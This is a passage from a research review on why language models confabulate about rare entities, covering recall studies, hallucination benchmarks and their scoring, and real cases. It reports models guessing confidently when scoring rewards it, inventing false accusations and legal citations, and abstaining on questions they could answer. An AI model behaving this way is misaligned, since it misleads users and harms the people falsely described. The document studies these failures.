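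The larger Gemma 3 models had no such training and followed an instruction to reason step by step. Reasoning increased the number of questions they got right at least once but reduced the number they got right consistently. The "more chances" explanation predicts this pattern, so it may be correct for these models. The experiment can't show that training made the difference, because the models also differ in size and in other ways.

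In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea by giving models far more chances. They used three models that can answer with thinking switched on or off, and sampled 100 answers in each mode to each question from SimpleQA Verified and EntityQuestions. The models did better with thinking on, and the gap persisted and often widened as the number of tries grew. If thinking only added chances, the results in the two modes should have converged.

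A model might also use thinking to deduce the answer from other facts. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the thinking-trained models had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and less than 20% of those they hadn't encoded. The gap suggests that thinking mainly helps models recall stored facts, but it doesn't rule out deduction, because a model that lacks one fact about an obscure band probably also lacks the related facts needed to deduce it.

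Gekhman and colleagues found two ways thinking helps. The first is extra computation. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking text with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Compared with no thinking, this filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the length mattered. But very long filler made the results worse, and no amount of it matched real thinking.

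The second is that related facts act as cues. With thinking turned off, the model gave the wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking turned on, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. The researchers then turned thinking off again and gave the model that list as context, without the statement that gave the answer. The model again named Birendra, but filler text of the same length didn't help.

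The cues can also be false, because the model generates them itself. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of answers were correct when every checkable fact in the thinking text was true, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. Part of that difference arises because hard questions produce more errors in both the thinking text and the answer, but a smaller difference remained among answers to the same question. The risk is greater for obscure entities, because the model is also likely to get related facts wrong.

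### Other cues that bring a fact back

A model that answers wrongly can sometimes complete the correct answer when given its first token. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. Across 16 open models, supplying the first token corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers of two or more tokens.

The token is also a hint, since anyone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris. To check for this, the researchers gave four of the models both a correct start and a wrong one that fitted the same type of answer and had seemed about equally likely. The models continued the correct start with more confidence in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the corrected errors therefore reflect stored knowledge, but the margin is modest, and hints may account for many of the others. The questions also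 covered general trivia rather than rare entities.

Removing a cue lowers accuracy. *ShadowBench* (2026) compared questions that name an entity with questions that leave the name out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correctly answered many of the direct questions about niche entertainment figures and works, but their scores fell by 16.7% and 20.6% respectively without the name. This fits the idea that recall of rare facts depends on the right cue. However, without the name, the model must also identify the entity, which requires a second fact it may lack.

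### The case for limited storage

The Gemma 3 models provide the clearest evidence that storage matters. The version with one billion parameters encoded 14% of the WikiProfile facts, and the version with 27 billion encoded 76%. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* explains that size should matter for arbitrary facts because no general rule can compress them. A model may be able to guess that a town was founded in the last 500 years, but it still needs about nine bits to store the exact year.

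Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, propose that stored facts interfere with one another. A network represents each fact as a direction in a space with many dimensions. If there are more facts than dimensions, some of the directions must overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. When the model retrieves fact $i$, with direction $\mathbf{v}_i$, it gets

$$\text{retrieved signal} = \lVert \mathbf{v}_i \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}_j.$$

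The first term is the signal from the fact itself, and the sum is noise from all the other facts. The typical overlap between two random directions in a space of $N$ dimensions is about $1/\sqrt{N}$, so quadrupling $N$ halves the overlap. Facts that appear more often in training have a stronger signal, so rare facts are the first to be lost in the noise. A larger model can recover some of them because it has less noise.

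To test this prediction, the researchers asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and scored 8,913 references for accuracy and relevance. For 16 models with published sizes, they fitted the formula

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19),$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in billions, $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. The formula explains 60% of the variation in quality. By its coefficients, ten times as many works on a topic improve the references about as much as doubling the size of the model.

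The largest model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on school dropout prevention in rural areas, which has 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters, some 30 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro has, to score 0.90 on the rarer topic. This estimate is weak because it extrapolates far beyond the data. The rarer topic is also hard because a list of ten references would have to include almost a third of the works counted. The study is correlational. Its first author co-founded the service that checked the references, though the service never accepted a fake reference as real in a check against human reviewers.

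The results fit interference but don't prove it, and they can't show whether the model lacks a fact or fails to recall it. A model that fails to list a paper might still recognise its title or complete its abstract. The theory also makes the two hard to distinguish, because a faint fact is present in the parameters but hidden by noise unless the prompt provides a strong cue. If the opening of a Wikipedia article is a strong enough cue, Calderon and colleagues would count the fact as encoded and the failure as one of recall, even though the cause is limited capacity.

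Their own data give some support to this reading. They conclude that larger models don't necessarily recall better, because recall failures rose from 13% of all facts in the smallest Gemma model to 32% in the largest. But the largest model had encoded more than five times as many facts, so it had many more that it could fail to recall. The share of encoded facts that each model recalled directly rose from 6% to 47%, so size seems to improve both encoding and recall.

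### When the right answer is far down the list

If a model has stored a fact and narrowly failed to produce it, the right answer should be among its leading candidates. *The Alignment Paradox* shows that it often isn't when small models are asked about rare entities. The paper examines confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens average at least 95% probability. On PopQA, the first token of the right answer was outside the 100 most likely tokens in 34.7% of Mistral-7B's confident errors and 19.0% of Qwen3-8B's. On TriviaQA, which has more questions about well-known subjects, the figures were 8.3% and 6.3%. When the models were sampled again on a mix of both kinds of question, the right answer appeared in only about 7% of Mistral-7B's new attempts and 6% of Qwen3-8B's.

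A low rank for the right answer's first token doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. Sok and colleagues' cue corrected about two thirds of errors when that token had ranked second to fifth, and less than a third when it had ranked below the top thousand, so the model had apparently stored some of those facts too. Nobody has tried a stronger cue, the full opening of an article, on the PopQA errors.

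Post-training also makes models appear more certain when they make these errors. On 22,267 questions, post-trained versions of five models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the base versions. The exact counts differ between the paper's tables, but all of them show a large increase. A model's confidence is therefore a poor indicator of what it has stored.

These results don't contradict those of Calderon and colleagues. Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B fall between the 4-billion and 12-billion-parameter Gemma models in size, and those Gemma models failed to encode 57% and 35% of the WikiProfile facts, respectively. Small models seem to lack many rare facts, while the best models have stored most of the ones that Wikipedia covers.

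### How rare is "rare"?

Much of the dispute depends on which facts count as rare. Calderon and colleagues wanted WikiProfile to contain facts that models had probably encoded, so that even small models would pass some of the tests. They took the facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles and excluded openings of fewer than 50 words. They also dropped a fact if a model with web search found more than one possible answer to any of its questions. The rare facts in WikiProfile are therefore ones that few people look up but that Wikipedia states clearly. Developers are likely to include Wikipedia in their training data, and other websites often copy it.

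*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) found something similar with 1,094 questions about long-tail facts on which documents give differing accounts. The three strongest of 32 models failed to recall any verified answer for only 2.2% to 2.7% of questions. They much more often gave some of the documented answers and left out others. The test is also lenient, since every question has documented answers and recalling any one of them counts as a success.

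A private person or a local firm may have no Wikipedia article, and the training text may mention them once or not at all. The singleton argument applies to such cases, and no cue can help a model recall a fact that was not in its training text. None of these studies tested whether models encode facts about people or firms like this. Such a test would be hard to run because it needs a passage that the model has probably read.

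WikiProfile's results suggest that encoding failures could easily become the main cause of errors on entities more obscure than any in the benchmark. From the most-viewed fifth of pages to the least-viewed fifth, Gemini 3 Pro's encoding failures rose from 0.5% to 5.5%, a factor of 11. Its direct recall failures on encoded facts rose from 15.4% to 36.7%, a factor of 2.4.

The more likely cause of an error therefore depends on the entity. If a frontier model gets a basic fact wrong about a minor band with a Wikipedia article, it has probably stored the fact and failed to recall it. If it gets the founder of a local plumbing firm wrong, it probably never stored the fact. For minor details from deep inside a Wikipedia article, either cause is plausible.

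### What each explanation implies for remedies

If recall is the problem, developers can improve a model without teaching it new facts. The simplest way is to let it think before it answers, though this uses more compute for every answer, and only 10% to 20% of the facts in WikiProfile needed it. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models don't use their best reasoning for recall by default, and that reinforcement learning can teach them to do better. Gekhman and colleagues calculated that Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on SimpleQA Verified would rise from 27.9% to 31.3% if it used only thinking text that contained facts, none of them false. Selecting that text requires a fact-checker, and theirs used web search.

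Sok and colleagues' cue isn't a fix by itself, because supplying it requires knowing the right answer. When they had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters and choose among the resulting answers by its own scores, it improved little. It usually scored its original wrong answer higher than the right one.

If the model hasn't stored the fact, a developer can train a larger model or add more training text about the missing entities. Both are expensive ways to cover the rarest entities, and neither can supply a fact that nobody has published. Giving the model a relevant document with the question works for both problems, since the document can help the model recall a stored fact or supply a missing one. Only this remedy could help with the plumbing firm, provided that a reliable document exists.

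A developer can also make a model less confident in its errors without improving its knowledge. *The Alignment Paradox* tested a limit on how far preference training can raise the probability of one answer over another. After eight passes through the training data, Mistral-7B made 1,559 confident errors with the limit and 2,409 with standard training. Accuracy was also higher with the limit, at 47.6% compared with 43.8%, but only because standard training had reduced the model's accuracy.

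## When a model guesses and when it admits ignorance

A model that never stored a rare fact, or can't recall it, can still avoid a false statement by answering "I don't know." It confabulates only if it guesses instead. Current models differ far more in how often they guess at missing facts than in how many facts they are missing.

### Three metrics from one set of answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, describes a closed-book test that measures knowledge and guessing separately. An automated agent running on GPT-5 wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources in fields including business, law, health and software, and discarded those that were ambiguous or too easy. Version 1.1, released in October 2026, has 3,000 questions and omits those that most models had learned to answer.

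The prompt asks for just the answer and adds that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. A second model then grades each response. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct because it is less precise than the question requires, and 28.0 is incorrect. If a model gives $c$ correct, $p$ partially correct and $i$ incorrect answers and abstains $a$ times, the three metrics are

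$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a},$$

$$\text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model didn't answer correctly, and estimates how often the model gave a wrong answer to them. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is right and wrong equally often scores zero.

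The model in the earlier example answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and abstains on 20. Its hallucination rate is 50% and its net score is 40. If it instead guesses wrong on the 20 it abstained on, its hallucination rate rises to 100% and its net score falls to 20.

The test doesn't group its questions by popularity, so it can't show directly how guessing changes with rarity. It also contains few first-seen cases. In the original set, fewer than 2% of the questions depended on information first published in 2025.

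### The standings in December 2026

In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum reasoning setting led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers, so Fable must have been wrong on about 12% of all questions. It failed to answer 21% correctly, so its hallucination rate, the share of those questions it answered wrongly, was roughly 12/21, or 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be between 51% and 63%.

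Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium reasoning setting and Gemini 4 Argon at its high one had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. At its high setting, Carbon had 58% accuracy, an 11% hallucination rate and a net score of 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Eleven percent of the 42% of questions it didn't answer correctly is 4.6%, and subtracting that from 58% gives a net score of 53.4, which matches the published score within rounding.

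The table compares four models on version 1.1. The Gemini and Opus figures date from October. The shares of wrong answers, Fable's hallucination rate and Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy are derived from the published metrics.

| Model and setting | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | Net score |
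|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 13% | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 21% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 4% | 46 |

Fable's scores include some answers from an Opus model, because Anthropic's fallback mechanism can pass it messages that Anthropic's safety filters flag. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded this for the first Fable 5 in about 8% of tasks across its whole set of benchmarks, mostly on scientific questions.

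### How the denominator changes the ranking

Fable gives fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than Opus 5.5, 12 compared with 17, even though its published hallucination rate is higher, at about 57% compared with 50%. An answer from Fable is also less likely to be wrong. Fable can answer more questions correctly, so it has fewer left on which to guess.

The share of answers that are wrong is the useful figure for someone reading an answer, but the tendency to guess matters more when the questions are about entities that the model mostly doesn't know. If each model knew only 20% of the answers on a set of obscure topics and guessed on the rest as often as it does on this benchmark, Fable would be wrong on 46% of all the questions, Opus on 40%, and Carbon at its high setting on 9%. About 70% of Fable's definite answers would be false, compared with 13% on the benchmark.

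Even specialist publications confuse the denominators. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, described the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then reported 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Those figures can't both be shares of total answers, because they add up to more than 100%. With the correct denominator, the model was wrong on about 40% of the questions, which matches its published net score of 13.

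The hallucination rate also has an odd property. If a model learns the answer to a question on which it used to abstain, its rate goes up, because the denominator shrinks while the number of wrong answers stays the same. This affects the composite Intelligence Index, in which Artificial Analysis gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the complement of the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. At Fable's level, those two components contribute

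$$10(0.79) + 5\left(1-\tfrac{12}{21}\right) = 10.04$$

points. If Fable correctly answered one more question in every hundred, in place of an abstention, they would contribute

$$10(0.80) + 5\left(1-\tfrac{12}{20}\right) = 10.00.$$

The model would answer more questions correctly and make no new mistakes, yet its index would fall slightly. The net score doesn't have this flaw, since it would rise from 67 to 68.

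Rates from different versions of the benchmark aren't comparable either. Argon's hallucination rate was 15% on the older questions and 4% on the newer ones, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed, from 51% to 50%. Removing questions that a model answers correctly can't change its hallucination rate, so dropping easy questions alone is unlikely to explain Argon's fall. For a model that is rarely wrong, a few questions with faulty answer keys could change the rate substantially.

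### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

The singleton theorem helps explain why a model confabulates after pretraining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues separately argue that confabulation persists after post-training because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance.

Suppose a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has probability $q$ of being right, its expected score is $q$ if it answers and zero if it abstains, so it should always answer to maximize its expected score. Even a random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than abstaining does.

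If a wrong answer costs $k$ points, the expected score for answering becomes

$$q - k(1-q),$$

which is positive only when

$$q > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
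| Answer only if the chance exceeds | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

AA-Omniscience's net score uses a penalty of 1, so a model gains by answering whenever it is more likely right than wrong.

Changing the scoring method can reverse a ranking. In Jackson and colleagues' original results from late 2025, GPT-5 at its high setting tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, while Claude 4.1 Opus had 36%. But GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, so it was wrong on about 49% of all questions and had a net score of about −10. Claude was wrong on about 31% and had the highest net score, 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero on this measure.

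Kalai and colleagues don't think a few specialised hallucination tests can fix the problem while the main leaderboards still reward guesses. They want the widely used benchmarks to penalise errors and to state in each question how confident a model should be before it answers. A model could then abstain from a question at a 90% threshold but answer it at 50%.

### How far the incentive explains the behaviour

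Public benchmarks that don't penalise wrong guesses give developers an incentive to train models that guess, but that doesn't prove the benchmarks cause the guessing. Developers choose their own training rewards and can penalise wrong guesses even if the benchmarks don't. Kalai and colleagues would reply that companies compete on those benchmarks, so a model that admits ignorance more often but scores lower is harder to release.

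Developments since AA-Omniscience introduced its penalty partly support them. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro led the leaderboard in late 2025 with a net score of 13, despite its 88% hallucination rate. Argon's 4% rate shows that a developer can nearly eliminate wrong guesses on such questions within a year. But the rate for Anthropic's top-scoring model rose from about 49% with Claude 4.1 Opus to about 57% with Fable 5.2, while its net score rose from 5 to 67. The question sets differ, so the change in the rate is uncertain. The net score rose too much for the difference in questions to matter, and most of the gain came from more correct answers.

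A penalty of 1 for each wrong answer still allows a lot of guessing. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Fable 5.1 had 67.2% accuracy and a 72.6% hallucination rate on the older questions, while Fable 5 had 65.4% accuracy and a 63.6% hallucination rate. By these figures, Fable 5.1 gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong answers per hundred questions than Fable 5, so their net scores were the same.

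People also disagree about how heavily to penalize a wrong answer. A bad suggestion in a brainstorming session is nearly harmless, while a false citation in a legal filing can be expensive. Stating the threshold in the question settles this, at least in a test. AA-Omniscience's prompt does so only partly, because it includes a warning that a wrong answer is worse than none but doesn't specify how much worse.

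A model that refuses every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of zero, which would have ranked it fourth among the 36 original models. Jackson and colleagues suggest halving the penalty, so that a model that answers everything and is right half the time would score 25 instead of zero. This would rank the more useful model higher, but guessing would then raise the expected score at any confidence above 33%, instead of 50%. The problem is now less pressing at the top of the leaderboard, where models score far above zero.

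Another difficulty is that the scoring gives no credit for a guess presented as uncertain. One example in the grading instructions is a response that admits ignorance of who proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy but gives Alvin Goldman and Carl Ginet as possibilities. The response counts as not attempted, even though Ginet is the right answer. Many users would find it more helpful than a bare refusal and safer than a confident answer of "Goldman".

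The most serious objection is that a penalty for wrong answers helps only if the model can detect when it is likely to be wrong. In the confident errors in *The Alignment Paradox*, the average token probability was at least 95%. A model that acted on those probabilities would still answer under a penalty of 9. Abstention can therefore work for rare entities only if models have some internal sign that a name is unfamiliar.

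### How a familiar name can trigger an answer

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked inside Google's small open Gemma 2 models for signs of whether an entity was known to the model. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared which features were active on the names of athletes, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model gave several correct facts about it, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features responded mainly to known entities and others mainly to unknown ones, whatever the type of entity.

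The researchers then changed the strength of these features while the chat version of the model answered questions. When they strengthened an "unknown entity" feature, the model tended to refuse questions about entities it knew. When they strengthened a "known entity" feature, it tended to invent facts about entities it didn't know. The features therefore influence whether the model answers. The researchers had found them in the base model, which suggests that post-training taught the chat model to use a signal that was already there.

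Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines to answer by default, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Features that represent being unable to answer become active whenever a user asks a question, and features for familiar entities suppress them. This suppression lets the model answer "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented name, it replies that it doesn't know. When the researchers activated the familiar-entity features for Batkin, the model made up an answer.

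The mechanism can fail when a model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the title of a famous paper that other people wrote. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal, but the model couldn't recall a correct title, so it produced a plausible one.

This suggests that the riskiest questions may be about entities mentioned often enough for a model to recognise the name but too rarely for it to retain the details, or about obscure details of famous entities. Questions about the most obscure entities may be less risky because the model could decline to answer them.

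Sun and colleagues' 2023 results allow an indirect check. The table uses their figures and, like AA-Omniscience, shows each model's wrong answers as a share of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

| Model | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 39% | 30% | 20% |
| Llama 2 70B | 36% | 38% | 41% |

GPT-4 behaved as the mechanism predicts. When it lacked an answer, it was twice as likely to give a wrong one about a popular entity as about an obscure one. Its answers about obscure entities were still less reliable, because it knew so much less about them. Llama 2 guessed slightly more often as entities became rarer, so it seems to have made little use of any such signal. A model's tendency to guess can therefore change with popularity, and the calculation above for obscure topics may be too pessimistic about a model like GPT-4.

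The intervention experiments show that the features can control refusal, but they don't show what share of ordinary errors occurs because a model misclassifies an unfamiliar entity as familiar. Lindsey and colleagues traced individual prompts, and their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of those they tried. Both studies used models from 2024. Gemini 4 Argon abstains much more than those models did, so its post-training may have changed how familiarity affects refusal.

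### Questions about things that don't exist

Invented entities give a cleaner test of guessing because every specific answer about them is false. Giordano and Razniewski used 100 of them, and *PhantomBench* (2026) tested 23 models with 62,411 invented terms and entities.

The models invented more when a question presumed that its subject was real. For example, "How deep is the Valdora Strait?" presumes that the strait exists, while "Is there a Valdora Strait?" does not. Ordinary questions about obscure people and places usually presume that the subject exists, because the person asking already knows that it does. A test that only asks models whether they recognise a name could therefore underestimate how much they invent in ordinary use.

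Larger versions of a model were sometimes worse than smaller ones. This would fit the familiar-entity mechanism if larger models recognise more names and parts of names, because more invented terms would then be partly familiar. Differences in post-training could also explain it. In 2025, Jackson and colleagues found a similar pattern with real facts, with larger open models showing higher accuracy but not consistently lower hallucination rates.

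*PhantomBench* also found that abstention on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with abstention on rare real concepts, but only 0.31 with abstention on common ones. A model's behaviour on invented terms is therefore a reasonable guide to how it handles rare real terms, but a poor one for common terms. This is useful for evaluation because invented terms are easy to produce and don't need a reliable source to check answers against.

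But the 0.78 correlation may also mean that a model declines questions about invented terms and rare real concepts because both are unfamiliar, even though it could have answered some of the questions about real concepts. Abstaining is always right when the term is invented, but when the concept is real, it is right only if the model would otherwise have answered incorrectly. An abstention rate doesn't show how often that was the case.

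### The price of abstention

Very small models can have very low hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B first, at 1%, on an earlier version of its leaderboard. In December 2026, LFM3-1.7B was third at 8%, behind the two Gemini models. A model that declines to answer almost every question gives users little information, even if it rarely hallucinates.

When a model knows a lot, it is harder to see how many correct answers it loses by declining to guess. On the older questions, Argon's accuracy was 50%, 5 points lower than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, an earlier Google model that was far weaker on most other tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). It seems more likely that Argon withheld some answers it would have got right than that it had retained fewer facts. Carbon, which followed a month later, gave about 10 more correct answers and 2.5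 more wrong ones per hundred questions on version 1.1. If Carbon knew no more than Argon, Argon had been declining questions it could have answered with about 80% accuracy. Carbon may well know more, in which case Argon lost fewer correct answers through caution than this comparison suggests.

HalluLens, a benchmark from Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), measures how often models refuse questions they should be able to answer. It generates questions from Wikipedia pages and counts any refusal as a false refusal, on the assumption that the page was in the model's training data. Its hallucination rate is the share of attempted questions that a model answers wrongly, so its figures aren't comparable with those Artificial Analysis publishes under the same name. A separate part of the benchmark has questions about invented animals, medicines, businesses and other entities, which a model should refuse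 to answer, so a model can't do well on both parts by always answering or always refusing.

Calling a refusal false assumes that the model has encoded the answer. This is reasonable for frontier models, which had encoded nearly all of the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, but doubtful for small models such as Gemma 3 1B, which had encoded few of them. Most of Gemma 3 1B's refusals would have been justified, even though the information was probably in its training data. Counting them as failures measures what the model failed to learn and doesn't show that it is too cautious.

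When a frontier model has stored a fact but can't recall it without more reasoning, abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer but worse than trying again. Carbon's hallucination rate was 4% at its medium reasoning setting and 11% at its high one, so more reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model more likely to abstain. It may help the model find the right answer to some questions but lead it to give a wrong answer to others instead of abstaining.

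How cautious a model should be depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. On the older questions, Argon had a net score of 42 and GPT-6 Astra 43, but Astra gave 13 more correct answers and about 11 more wrong ones per hundred questions. A slightly larger penalty for wrong answers would have put Argon ahead. On version 1.1, Fable 5.2 gives 21 more correct answers per hundred than Carbon at its high setting, and seven or eight more wrong ones. Fable is therefore the better choice for this mix of questions unless a wrong answer does nearly three times as much harm as a right one does good. On questions about obscure entities, Fable may have a smaller advantage in knowledge and make more extra wrong guesses, so Carbon could be the better choice even when wrong answers do less harm than that.

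## Which failures this predicts when frontier models are used

If rarity causes errors, people should run into them when they ask about rare subjects, such as private individuals, minor court cases, unusual drug names and little-used software. Each prediction could be wrong, because a model may know more than expected, decline to answer, or find the answer on the web. Most tests so far cover models from 2025 or open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

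### Biographies of little-known people

A model will probably invent details when asked to describe a person who appears in few texts. This prediction is wrong if models describe such people accurately or say that they don't know them.

In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026), a software engineering researcher, tested this by giving each model the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and marking the false statements himself. His results list 33 models, although he gives the number as 29 in the text. Thirteen models made no errors, six made one or two, and fourteen made at least four.

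Most of the invented details were plausible for a European computer scientist. Models placed his doctorate in Lille or Bordeaux instead of Rennes, or dated it to 2007 or 2009 instead of 2008. Three models listed a European Research Council award that he never won. Others credited him with software that other people wrote, including a tool by his former students.

The 13 models with no errors, which include GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, show that confabulation about a little-known person isn't inevitable. Some of them may have avoided errors by writing less. GPT-5 nano made no errors and gave the shortest response, while gpt-oss-20b gave the longest, about eight times as long, and made at least ten. Monperrus counted false statements but not true ones, so a response of "I don't know" scores as well as a full and accurate biography.

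Newer models weren't reliably better. Gemini 2.0 Flash made no errors, but Gemini 3 Pro made four. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 made none, but GPT-5.1 made two. The test used one prompt about one person, so differences this small could be due to chance.

Monperrus regards himself as representative of average people, but most people have no publications or university web page. He also has no known namesakes. A model might invent more details about someone with almost no public record because its training data contains less about them, or invent fewer because it doesn't recognise the name. One researcher's biography isn't enough to determine which effect is larger.

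The most harmful errors are false accusations. In March 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, he got a false story that he had murdered two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children.

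Courts have not always treated such statements as defamation. The American radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT output given to a journalist described a lawsuit as accusing Walters of embezzlement. In May 2025, a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI. The court based its decision on fault, harm and how a reasonable reader would have understood the output, so the ruling is not evidence that the model was accurate.

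These cases prove that models have made false accusations, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens, because people complain mainly about the worst ones. They also can't show that obscurity was the cause. Walters was a minor public figure, and a model may also confuse a well-known person with someone else. A proper test would ask models about a random sample of consenting people and compare the results for those with many mentions in public text and those with few.

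### Obscure court cases

Models are likely to invent more about lower-court decisions than about famous rulings, which textbooks and later judgments repeat. In 2024, Dahl and colleagues confirmed this for an earlier generation of models by asking specific questions about randomly chosen US federal cases. GPT-4 hallucinated in 58% of its answers and Llama 2 in 88%. The models generally did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on those from district courts, the lowest level.

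*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives newer models a harder kind of legal test, but doesn't separate famous cases from obscure ones. It has 950 opening questions about law, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the model under test has to cite a source for each factual claim. In the first three subjects, an automated judge looks up the source, reads the full text where possible, and counts a claim as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist, has the wrong details or doesn't support the claim.

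The hallucination rate in these subjects is the share of checked claims that fail. A true claim with the wrong source also fails, so the rate is higher than the share of false claims. In a check of just over 120 claims, the judge's decisions about whether a source supported a claim matched those of human annotators 87.9% of the time.

Without web search, 33.5% of claims on the legal questions failed for GPT-5.2 with thinking and 44.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. On research questions and medical guidelines, the rates were 74% to 86%. The legal rates may be lower because an answer can rest on a well-known rule of evidence, as in a question about whether a witness may testify that a defendant had talked of visiting his mother. This fits the prediction, but the subjects differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence.

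More reasoning reduced GPT-5.2's legal hallucination rate but not Opus 4.5's. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 25.7% at its highest setting, with a small rise in between. Opus 4.5's rate stayed near 45% at every setting, although it cited more distinct sources as its reasoning effort increased. Extra reasoning can therefore produce more claims to check without making each one more reliable.

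On the legal questions, models also hallucinated more often in later turns of a conversation. Across the subjects that required citations, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later. A false citation from an early turn could therefore end up in the final draft of a legal document.

Such drafts do reach courts. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of decisions about filings with AI-fabricated material, which had more than 500 entries by late 2025. The database shows that the problem is real, but it can't be used to test the effect of rarity, because it includes only filings that someone caught, and nobody knows how many correct citations to obscure cases the same models produced.

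### Rare diseases and unusual drug names

In medicine, a model should make more errors about rare diseases than about common ones when the questions are otherwise alike. It should also do worse when a question uses a drug's less common name.

The medical part of *HalluHard* doesn't test the first prediction, because its questions come from published guidelines and aren't sorted by how rare the disease is. One question is about the role of protein kinase inhibitors in treating cancer, which isn't an obscure subject. Yet without search, 74.0% of claims from GPT-5.2 with thinking and 85.6% of claims from Opus 4.5 failed.

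A likely reason is that a well-known document can contain facts that hardly anyone repeats. In every subject with citations, models cited a source for content it didn't support more often than they got the source itself wrong. Fan and colleagues suggest that titles appear all over the web, while detailed findings usually appear only in the full text. Measuring a disease's popularity would miss this kind of rarity, just as measuring a town's popularity misses rare facts about it, such as its founding date.

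Drug names allow a cleaner test because the same drug can have several names. In 2024, Gallifant and colleagues swapped brand and generic names in medical exam questions and found that accuracy dropped by 1% to 10%. The medical facts hadn't changed, so a model that knew both names well should have scored the same. However, the researchers suspected that models had seen the original questions in training, so part of the drop may come from disrupting memorised questions. The drop may also be different in current models.

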